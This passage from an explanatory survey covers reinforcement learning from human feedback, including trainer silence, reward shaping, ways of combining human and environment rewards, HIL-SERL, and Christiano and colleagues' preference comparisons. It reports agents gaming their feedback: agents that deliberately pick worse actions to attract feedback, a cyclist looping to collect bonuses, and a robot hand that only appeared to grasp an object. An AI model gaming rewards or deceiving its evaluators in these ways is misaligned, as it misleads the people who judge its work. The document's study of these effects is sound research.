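| Punishment-focused | 76 steps, 15 signals | 191 steps, 37 signals | 51 steps, 11 signals |

SABL failed to learn the policy in most runs when it assumed a reward-focused trainer but had a punishment-focused one, or the reverse. Misinterpreting silence can therefore harm learning more than ignoring it.

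The punishment-focused trainer needed the fewest signals because a learner that makes fewer mistakes is punished less often, and I-SABL treats the more frequent silence as approval. However, few people teach this way. The simulated trainers also followed exactly the model that the programs assumed, with an error rate of 5%. The real volunteers made mistakes in about 8.5% of their explicit signals, and the Mechanical Turk workers who trained dogs and robots made mistakes in about 3.4% of theirs.

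### When trainers taper off

Both programs treat the trainer's strategy as fixed. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. But one participant described praising every correct response at first and only some of them later, while ignoring errors throughout. Silence therefore indicated an error at first, but later it could also follow a correct response.

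This could make a reward-focused trainer's satisfaction look like disapproval. With the weights from the example, five silences would more than cancel three earlier praises, and the agent might abandon a correct action. I-SABL would adjust its estimate of the trainer's strategy as the silences accumulated, but perhaps slowly, because it gives old and new responses equal weight. The volunteer studies hardly tested this problem because people ended the session when they thought the dog had learned enough, whereas a household robot would keep working after its owner stopped praising it.

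*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that trainers' feedback in the museum study with Super Mario increased early in training and then dropped sharply. The study also tested whether a trainer's face could serve as another signal. A neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the press was positive or negative. Its accuracy was 66% to 78%, depending on the experimental condition, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was most accurate for trainers who were competing with their families and had been told to use facial expressions. But the video came only from moments when the trainer pressed a key, so the test doesn't show whether a silent trainer's face is informative.

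An agent can also encourage its trainer to keep training it. Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris for as long as they liked over seven days (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, 2013). Sixteen saw only the game, and another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, measured by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had received feedback.

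| Display | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Lines per game at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | – | 927 |
| Performance | 220% | 165% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 128% | 390% | 645 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave nearly five times as much feedback as those who saw only the game, yet their agents scored lowest. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that trainers pressed keys just to lower the uncertainty bar, which fell with any key press, whether or not the judgement was right.

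Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this explanation in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, using the recordings of people who had seen only the game. They added random praise or criticism to 25% of the steps on which the trainer had been silent, and retrained the agents. The scores fell to about the level of the uncertainty group. Random key presses would therefore be enough to explain that group's low scores, but the test does not show that people really pressed at random. It also suggests that an agent that skips silent steps learns better when the trainer says nothing than when the trainer feels obliged to comment.

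An agent can also attract feedback by making mistakes. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), tested agents that deliberately chose actions they rated as worse whenever their trainers' feedback became sparse. According to Li and colleagues' summary, these agents received feedback more often than ordinary TAMER agents but performed worse. An agent can get useful judgements with less harm to its performance by choosing which questions to ask the trainer.

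### Replacing an absent trainer

Once the trainer has left for good, a learned model can supply the missing feedback. For GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues used the period when the person was still teaching to train a neural network to predict the trainer's scores. They set aside one in five recorded attempts to check its predictions. GUIDE's agent can keep practising with the predicted scores after the feedback stops, whereas a TAMER agent stops learning.

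GUIDE's continuous scores also avoid silence while the trainer is present, but the trainer can still stop paying attention. If the trainer looks away and leaves the mouse in the scoring window, the program would presumably keep recording the last score as a real judgement, and the network would learn from it.

If the trainer becomes stricter during the session, the network learns a mixture of the early and late standards. Ji and Chen reduced this problem by comparing neighbouring scores. They also warn that a model of one person can reproduce that person's biases and lapses of attention, so they combined the trainers' models by vote.

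Even with voting, the agent may reach situations that no trainer judged, because its behaviour keeps changing after the trainers leave. The model still produces a score in those situations, and nobody is watching to correct it.

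## How can human signals be combined with a reward the task already supplies?

When a task has an environment reward, the agent can keep learning after the trainer leaves, even in situations that no trainer has judged. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) call human feedback rich but flawed and environment reward poor but flawless. Trainers make mistakes, while the environment reward gives little information about any single move but defines which policy is best. Researchers combine the two to get both the fast early learning that human teaching provides and the higher final performance of agents that learn without a trainer.

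### Which bonuses are safe?

The obvious method is to add the human signal to the environment reward as a bonus. The agent then maximises the sum, but the best policy for the sum may be a bad one for the task. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for getting closer to its goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer, whose bonuses for getting the ball may add up to more than the reward for scoring.

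These are positive circuits created by programmers. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the environment reward plus this bonus:

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

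Here γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

In the nine-square grid, the potential could be minus the number of moves to the goal, which is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 1, each move towards the goal earns a bonus of +1 and each move away earns −1. If the agent goes up, right, down and left, it returns to the start with bonuses of +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. The cyclist could collect bonuses by riding in circles because it earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away.

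With a lower discount factor, the bonuses from a single loop may not add up to 0, but they still cancel over the whole course of action. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as the potential is 0 where the task ends. In the grid, that is 4 for every course of action:

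| Course of action, with γ = 0.9 | Total discounted bonus |
|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal | 1.3 + 1.08 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 4 |
| One loop, then the shortest route | 1.3756 + 0.6561 × 4 = 4 |
| The loop for ever | 1.3756 ÷ (1 − 0.6561) = 4 |

A potential-based bonus can't change which course of action is best, but it can help the agent find it sooner because it rewards a good first move immediately. A bad choice of potentials can also slow the agent down, according to the Brown University slides. In the humanoid robot tests reported in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, these bonuses sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended less on how large the designer made them.

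Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every task. Later researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time and to a similar bonus based on both states and actions, as Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

Raw human praise doesn't have the required form. To give it that form, a trainer would have to criticise every step back exactly as strongly as they had praised the step forward, even when tired or bored. The people who taught Ho and colleagues' virtual dog didn't do this, and their responses around a loop added up to more than 0.

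### Four ways to pass on a trainer's opinion

Knox and Stone took Ĥ, the model of the trainer's feedback, from TAMER agents that people had already trained, and tested eight ways of using it to help a Sarsa agent learn from the environment reward. One method turned Ĥ into a potential by giving each state the highest feedback that Ĥ predicted for any action there. This had less effect than any other method. They suggest that feedback shows which action is better in a given state but not which state is better to be in, and a potential needs information about which states are better.

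Four other methods worked better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), the researchers named these four and tried them on a second task. In the formulas, R is the environment reward, Q is Sarsa's estimate of an action value, and β is the weight given to the human model:

| Method | Rule | What the human model affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a) | the reward the agent learns from |
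| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a) | the choice of action and the updates to Q |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a), used only to choose actions | the choice of action |
| Control sharing | with probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise Sarsa chooses | the choice of action |

β shrinks after each attempt at the task, except in Q augmentation. In the 2010 experiments, it shrank by 2% each time. Suppose Sarsa's estimates are −80 for accelerating left and −70 for accelerating right, while the human model predicts +1 for left and −1 for right. With β at 10, action biasing changes the totals to −70 and −80, so the car goes left. After 35 attempts, β is just under 5, and the car would go right if Sarsa's estimates were still the same. By then, however, it has had 35 attempts to learn the value of going left. The shrinking weight also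 makes reward shaping less dangerous, because a bonus that fades to nothing can't mislead the agent forever.

The 2010 experiments used Mountain Car and the models of two earlier trainers, one typical and the other the best of 19. Each agent made 500 attempts. With both models, action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more than the best trainer's TAMER agent did alone. Almost all the methods that beat Sarsa's final performance also beat a Sarsa agent that had 1,000 attempts, so the human model did more than speed up learning.

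The methods' performance depended on the starting values of Q. Sarsa alone did best when they were all 0, which is optimistic in Mountain Car because every step gives a reward of −1. With human guidance, this optimism was counterproductive because the values of the actions that the trainer liked dropped to realistic levels when the agent tried them, and the untried actions then looked better. Knox and Stone avoided this by starting the values at about −120, so that good actions gained value when the agent tried them.

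The second task, in 2012, was cart pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at the end. Q augmentation also beat both, but by less. Reward shaping did not significantly change Sarsa's performance, even with the best weight Knox and Stone tried.

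They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the updates to Q. A bonus is meant to make the agent explore promising actions. Action biasing and control sharing do this directly and leave the agent to learn accurate values from the real reward. With reward shaping, the agent first has to learn values that are wrong for the task.

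This explanation fits both tasks, but the evidence comes from only three human models, one of them trained by a researcher, and a single learning algorithm.

### When the trainer comes back

In those experiments, the trainer had finished before the agent started learning from the environment reward. Knox and Stone also wanted trainers to be able to step in at any time. A weight that only shrinks over time doesn't allow this, because the newest feedback would get the least weight.

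In the simultaneous version, the weight depends on how recently the trainer taught the agent in similar situations. The agent describes a situation with features, such as the overlapping bell curves for the car's position and speed, and each feature has a trace between 0 and 1. During teaching, the traces of the active features rise. When there is no teaching, all traces shrink by a constant factor at each step. If fᵢ is how active a feature is now and eᵢ is its trace, the weight is:

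β = c × (sum of eᵢ × fᵢ) ÷ (sum of fᵢ)

The constant c sets the largest possible weight and was 100 for action biasing in Mountain Car. If two features are active at 1 and 0.5, with traces of 0.8 and 0.2, the weight is 100 × (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 1.5 = 60. On a part of the hill where both traces are 0.05, the weight is 5. After the trainer leaves, the weight falls towards 0 everywhere, and the agent relies on what it has learned from the environment reward.

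One of the researchers trained agents this way, either from the start or after 20 to 25 attempts without a trainer. Each session took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart pole. Both action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa on both tasks, and even the least convincing result on cart pole earned almost twice Sarsa's reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

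Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent may mix good and bad actions within a short time, which makes it hard for a trainer to give clear feedback.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

The weight β depends on when the trainer gave feedback, but not on how trustworthy the feedback was. In *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), the feedback instead serves as a set of labels, "right" or "wrong", some of which are mistaken. The method has one setting, C, the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is:

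C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose a trainer has called an action right three times and wrong once, so Δ is 2. If labels are correct 80% of the time, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If they are correct only 55% of the time, the probability is about 60%.

The agent also needs such a probability from its own experience. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value for each action many times and uses the fraction of rounds in which an action comes out highest as that action's probability. It then multiplies this probability by the one from the feedback and rescales the products to add up to 1.

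If experience gives the action a 30% chance of being best and its only alternative 70%, the reliable trainer's labels raise the 30% to 87%. The unreliable trainer's labels raise it only to 39%, so the agent would still favour the alternative. As the agent gains experience, its own probabilities become more extreme and can eventually outweigh the trainer's mistakes, so the labels don't need a separate weight that decreases over time.

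Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost, and in Frogger it had to cross a road and avoid cars and water. A program acted as the trainer. The table shows each method's gain in reward over 300 games, compared with an agent without a trainer, as a share of the maximum possible reward:

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect trainer | Frogger, perfect trainer | Pac-Man, moderate trainer | Frogger, moderate trainer |
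|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The perfect trainer labelled every action correctly. The moderate one labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time.

Policy Shaping scored −0.01 in one of the Pac-Man tests with poorer feedback, where the other methods did much worse: action biasing scored −0.33 and control sharing −2.87. The paper labels this test inconsistently, so it isn't clear whether the feedback was rare or unreliable. Policy Shaping never did noticeably worse than the agent without a trainer, which is probably its main advantage.

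In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, only Policy Shaping still helped. The other methods used the settings that suited the small game, and the influence of human feedback faded before the agent had learned much. Better settings might have helped, but someone would have to find new ones for each task, whereas Policy Shaping's C depends only on the trainer.

The method still needs an estimate of the trainer's accuracy. When the true accuracy was 80%, an estimate of 55% made the feedback nearly useless. An estimate of 100% sped up learning in these games, but in general it could make the agent settle on a bad policy.

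The simulated trainer also made its mistakes at random, whereas people tend to repeat theirs. If a person gives a move the same wrong label five times, the formula with C at 0.7 assigns that label a probability of nearly 99%.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 people, who judged moves in videos of Pac-Man games. The agent then played 1,000 games using those judgements, with C set to 0.7. It averaged 462 and 413 on the two boards, compared with 426 and 354 without a trainer and 444 and 372 with a program as the trainer.

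The researchers had expected the program to be better than the people. But the program was based on only one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won. People seem to have accepted more than one good way to play. Their judgements also became less useful when the researchers told them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, with average scores of 447 and 371.

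### Stepping in before the mistake

With all these methods, the agent can still make a mistake before the trainer comments on it, which can be expensive on a physical robot. Abel and colleagues describe a scheme in which a person blocks bad actions. If the agent tries to step into a lava pit, the person keeps it in place and gives it a large negative reward.

The person blocking actions doesn't need perfect knowledge. Suppose their estimates of the action values are never off by more than 5, and they allow every action they estimate to be at most 10 worse than the one they rate highest. They will never block the best action, because they can underrate it by at most 5 and overrate another by at most 5. Any action they allow is at most 20 worse than the best. The experiments used programs in place of people because having a person check every step would take too long.

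A person can also take the controls. In HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a robot arm learns from a rare success signal and from human takeovers. According to Tech Briefs, the study later appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*. Training has four stages:

1. An operator steers the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images.
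2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. The network gives it a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in some tasks.
4. During practice, the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from, then hands control back.

The robot stores the demonstrations in one dataset, its practice in another, and the takeovers in both. Each update draws equally from the two datasets, so the small amount of human data has a large influence. The robot uses the success signal to estimate how good the human actions are, so it doesn't have to copy them and can switch to a faster way to finish if it finds one.

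A human takeover is close to control sharing, because it changes what the robot does and leaves the reward alone. It gives the robot a whole series of actions, which is far more information than a key press, but the trainer has to be able to do the task.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning, in which the robot copies human actions and gets no reward. For most tasks, the imitation learner had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of human corrections. Each figure for success comes from 100 trials:

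| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a computer | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Pick up a USB connector and plug it in | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Mount a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Pass an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt onto pulleys with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
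| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% |

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. A discount factor below 1 makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation learning doesn't reward finishing faster than the person being copied.

The share of time the operator was in control fell to 0% during training in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it. Early takeovers were long, and later ones were brief. The researchers warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success early on, because the robot then overestimates how well its own actions will turn out.

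Corrections mattered a great deal in some tasks but not in others. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never mounted the dashboard panel, but it flipped the object every time. The Jenga robot also learned without corrections, because a person can't usefully intervene during a whip stroke. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested this way.

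These results are strong evidence that a rare reward and a modest amount of human help can be enough for a robot to learn a difficult physical skill. But the number of takeovers understates the human effort, because someone has to watch the robot throughout training in case it needs help. The robot also learned each task separately, with a new success detector and new demonstrations.

By 2026, HIL-SERL had become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, compares a new method with it on five tasks with a real robot arm, starting each with 20 demonstrations and continuing with corrections. The method in *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* saved human effort and reduced the loss of performance under changed conditions by 47.6%.

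Researchers now also use human corrections to improve vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several such systems, including HAPO, which uses people's interventions to steer a model away from bad movements. The paper criticises this work for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task instead of splitting it into stages, and for paying too little attention to changes in the camera images.

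## How can a few hundred comparisons train a complex behaviour?

In HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot whenever it practises, which is feasible because each task takes only one to six hours of practice. An agent that learns an Atari game from the screen needs far more. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million steps at 15 steps a second, or about 926 hours of play. A trainer working 40 hours a week would need 23 weeks to watch it all.

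They instead ask people about a small sample of the agent's behaviour and fit a reward model to the answers. The model supplies a reward at every step, including the steps nobody saw. For each Atari game, trainers made 5,500 comparisons, or about one for every 9,000 steps. The clips they watched made up 0.55% of the agent's play, and judging them took around five hours.

### Three processes side by side

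The program runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return from those scores.
2. The program takes pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a trainer as clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The trainer picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
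3. The program refits the reward model to the trainer's comparisons, and the first process then uses the updated model.

None of the processes waits for the others, so the agent can keep practising while the trainer takes a break. The reward therefore changes while the agent is learning to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, because these cope well with a changing reward. COACH is also a policy gradient algorithm, but its trainer takes the critic's place. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the agent keeps an ordinary critic, which the trainer affects only through the reward model.

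Most of the trainers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. The instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. They were to ignore whether the agent in one clip had more lives left or had reached a higher level. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

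### From choices to rewards

The trainer never gives a number, so the program has to work out rewards from choices. It assumes that the trainer is more likely to choose a clip if the rewards of its steps add up to more. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the probability that the trainer prefers the first is:

P₁ = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the sums are 3 and 2, the formula gives 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

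This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. The formula ignores timing within a clip, so an event counts equally at the beginning and at the end. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most later work also assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, although other researchers have challenged this assumption.

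To fit the reward model, the program minimises a loss over all the stored comparisons:

loss = −Σ (μ₁ × log P₁ + μ₂ × log P₂)

P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the trainer chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards pairs the trainer couldn't compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the trainer chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the trainer chooses the second. For a tie it is 0.81, which the program can reduce to 0.69 by making the two sums equal, so ties train the model to rate the two clips about equally.

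One answer covers two clips of about 25 steps each and doesn't show which steps mattered. To reduce the loss, the program pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip and pushes down that of every step in the other. The push is proportional to how unexpected the answer was. It is 0.27 per step if the trainer chooses the clip with the 73% chance, and 0.73 if the trainer chooses the other one. The reward model assigns credit to particular kinds of steps over many comparisons. Moments when an enemy ship explodes appear mostly in chosen clips, so their predicted reward rises. Empty stretches of sky appear in chosen and rejected clips alike, so the pushes roughly cancel.

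### Mistakes, missing zero points and fading questions

People sometimes press the wrong key when one clip is obviously better. The basic formula makes such slips almost impossible. If the sums are 12 and 2, it gives the second clip a chance of less than 0.005%, and a slip adds 10 to the loss. Training would then distort the reward model to fit the slip. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the trainer answers at random 10% of the time. In the first example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%. In the second, the worse clip has a 5% chance of being chosen, so a slip adds only about 3.

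Comparisons also can't show whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1. Both clips have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both sums equally. In Kermitbot's maze, such a constant could create positive circuits. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to average 0 and rescale them to a fixed spread.

They also removed the endings from the tasks. An attempt no longer stopped when a simulated robot fell over, and the Atari agents received no signal that a game had ended. An ending reveals information about the goal, and the researchers wanted the agent to learn the goal from comparisons alone. For the same reason, they covered the score display in all seven Atari games and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. Removing the endings also makes the unknown constant harmless, because the agent can no longer gain or lose reward by prolonging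 an attempt.

The reward model averages the outputs of three neural networks, together called an ensemble. Each network learns from a different random sample of the comparisons, with some repeated and others missing. The program sets aside about 37% of the comparisons for each network and uses them to check that the network hasn't just memorised its training data. If the networks' predictions for a pair of clips differ, the existing comparisons probably don't settle which clip is better. The program gives these pairs priority when choosing what to show the trainer, though this made performance worse in some tasks.

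The program asked for comparisons less often as training went on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an agent acting at random before any learning. In Atari, the first 500 came from such an agent, and the program trained the reward model on them before the agent began to learn, so that a meaningless reward wouldn't lead the agent into bad habits it couldn't unlearn. The rate of comparisons then fell to half its initial value by 5 million frames and to a tenth by 45 million. The early comparisons gave the agent a useful reward from the start, and the later ones covered situations that only a more skilled agent reaches. The Atari reward model also learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old behaviour didn't outweigh new behaviour.

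### Eight robots and seven games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had an environment reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained some agents on the environment reward itself and others on answers from a program that always chose the clip with more environment reward.

The eight robot tasks took place in a physics simulator. In most, a simulated body with several joints had to move to the right. In the others, the agent had to keep one or two poles upright or reach for a target. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched agents that learned from the environment reward on all eight tasks, though its progress was less steady. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's error-free answers.

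With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained directly on the environment reward. This is odd, because the answers contain no information that the reward doesn't. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also learns to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. In the published version, they add that differences in reward scale or the amount of exploration might also explain the result.

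In Ant, a four-legged robot, human trainers clearly did better than the program. However, the researchers had told them to put standing upright first and speed second. The environment reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The result therefore shows that a one-sentence instruction can work better than a hand-written bonus, but it is weaker evidence that people's own judgement helps.

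The Atari games were harder. The table shows how agents did with answers from the program, compared with agents that learned from the environment reward:

| Game | Result with the program's answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched or came close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | never matched, but often passed the first level |
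| Breakout | never matched, but scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | learned poorly, as did the agent with the environment reward |

On most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 from the program, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues list human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons. When a contractor answers many questions in one burst, those comparisons all come from the same stage of the agent's learning.

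Human comparisons worked worst in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the environment reward. An agent there has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by driving at random. The instructions asked only for as many overtakes as possible, but the trainers also preferred clips in which the car made some progress towards overtaking, so the agent could improve before its first success. It did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the environment reward, and about as well as DQN, an older algorithm that also outperforms that baseline.

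The results with human trainers come from a single run per task, while the other results average three or five runs. In two of the robot tasks, the trainer was one of the researchers. The results are fairly convincing about the general pattern across 15 tasks, but not about the exact ranking of human and simulated trainers on any one task.

Zhang and colleagues describe how Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in 2018 by adding human demonstrations. The agent first learns from the demonstrations, and the reward model then ranks human play above the agent's in every comparison between the two.

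### A backflip in 900 answers

The method is most useful when nobody knows how to write the reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to drive alongside the other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it.

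OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time to learn the backflip, in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. This practice is why so few human answers can be enough. Nine hundred choices between two clips carry roughly 900 bits of information, far too little to specify how each joint should move from moment to moment. The choices only have to train the reward model to recognise a good backflip. The agent then finds the movements by trial and error, without further human input.

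OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that increased with its height, and added smaller terms for joint movement and backward motion. The robot that learned from this formula also did a backflip, but the researchers judged it less elegant. Their team had also supplied the comparisons, so this is more an illustration than a test.

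The researchers trained all three of the new behaviours themselves, including the backflip. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the study, nevertheless gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn with "as little as 30 minutes" of feedback from a non-expert. The evidence that contractors can use the method comes from the tasks with an existing reward, where clear instructions were easy to write.

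The trainer also has to recognise good behaviour from a clip. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it.

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, since even free comparisons would save only about 60% of the total. This calculation assumes tasks that anyone can judge after a few minutes of practice.

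### What happens if a part is missing

Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The program answered the comparisons in these tests, 700 per robot task and at least 5,000 per Atari game, so the results show how each part affects learning but not how it affects a human trainer.

In one test, the researchers replaced comparisons with scores, training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though a score carries more information than a choice. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied greatly in those tasks. When a model is trained to predict exact totals, the clips with the largest totals dominate its training, while a comparison depends only on which total is larger. In Atari, neither method was consistently better, but there the researchers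 had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removes the problem.

They also preferred comparisons because, in their experience, people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially in the robot tasks. This test couldn't measure that difference. The GUIDE trainers' scores later turned out to be inconsistent too.

In the robot tasks, agents learned much less from the same number of comparisons when trainers compared single frames instead of clips. A longer clip gives the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, because one answer has to cover more steps. The best length depends on how long people take to judge a clip. Trainers needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so in early experiments, clips shorter than 1 to 2 seconds saved hardly any time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the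 clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

The most revealing test was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early comparisons used clips of the agent playing as a beginner, which covered only part of the game. The reward model had apparently learned that missing the ball is bad, but not how much better it is to score. Once the agent stopped missing, it spent its time in situations that no trainer had judged. If comparisons continue during training, a trainer sees the endless rally next to a clip with a winning shot and can choose the latter. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback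 while the agent learns, rather than all in advance.

### Earlier ways to learn from preferences

None of the main ideas was entirely new in 2017. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had tested an agent that learned from an expert's rankings, first with one robot in a maze and then with two interacting robots. They wanted a method for swarms of simple robots, because an expert can recognise good swarm behaviour but can hardly demonstrate it or say what reward each robot should get.

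A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of questions. The agent shows a complete attempt at the task, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program describes an attempt by the share of time that the agent spent in each of several kinds of situation, and values it with a weighted sum:

value of an attempt = w₁ × share of time in situation 1 + w₂ × share of time in situation 2 + …

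Each ranking rules out some combinations of weights. If an attempt with more time near the hilltop wins, for example, the hilltop's weight must be relatively high. The program then looks for a policy that seems likely to beat the current best under the remaining combinations. About 15 rankings were enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent chose drug doses over 12 months. A program supplied the rankings, and for the cancer task it preferred the attempt with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

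*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, introduced comparisons of short clips, also in 2012. The program shows an expert two runs from the same starting state, usually 10 or 20 steps long, and assumes the expert prefers the one that looks more like a target policy they have in mind. It keeps a large sample of policies that fit the answers so far and finally picks the most probable one. The program learned four standard control tasks. In one of them, a two-part robot swings itself into a handstand, and 25 randomly chosen questions were enough to learn it. But the expert was again a program, and it answered exactly as the method assumed, apart from random errors.

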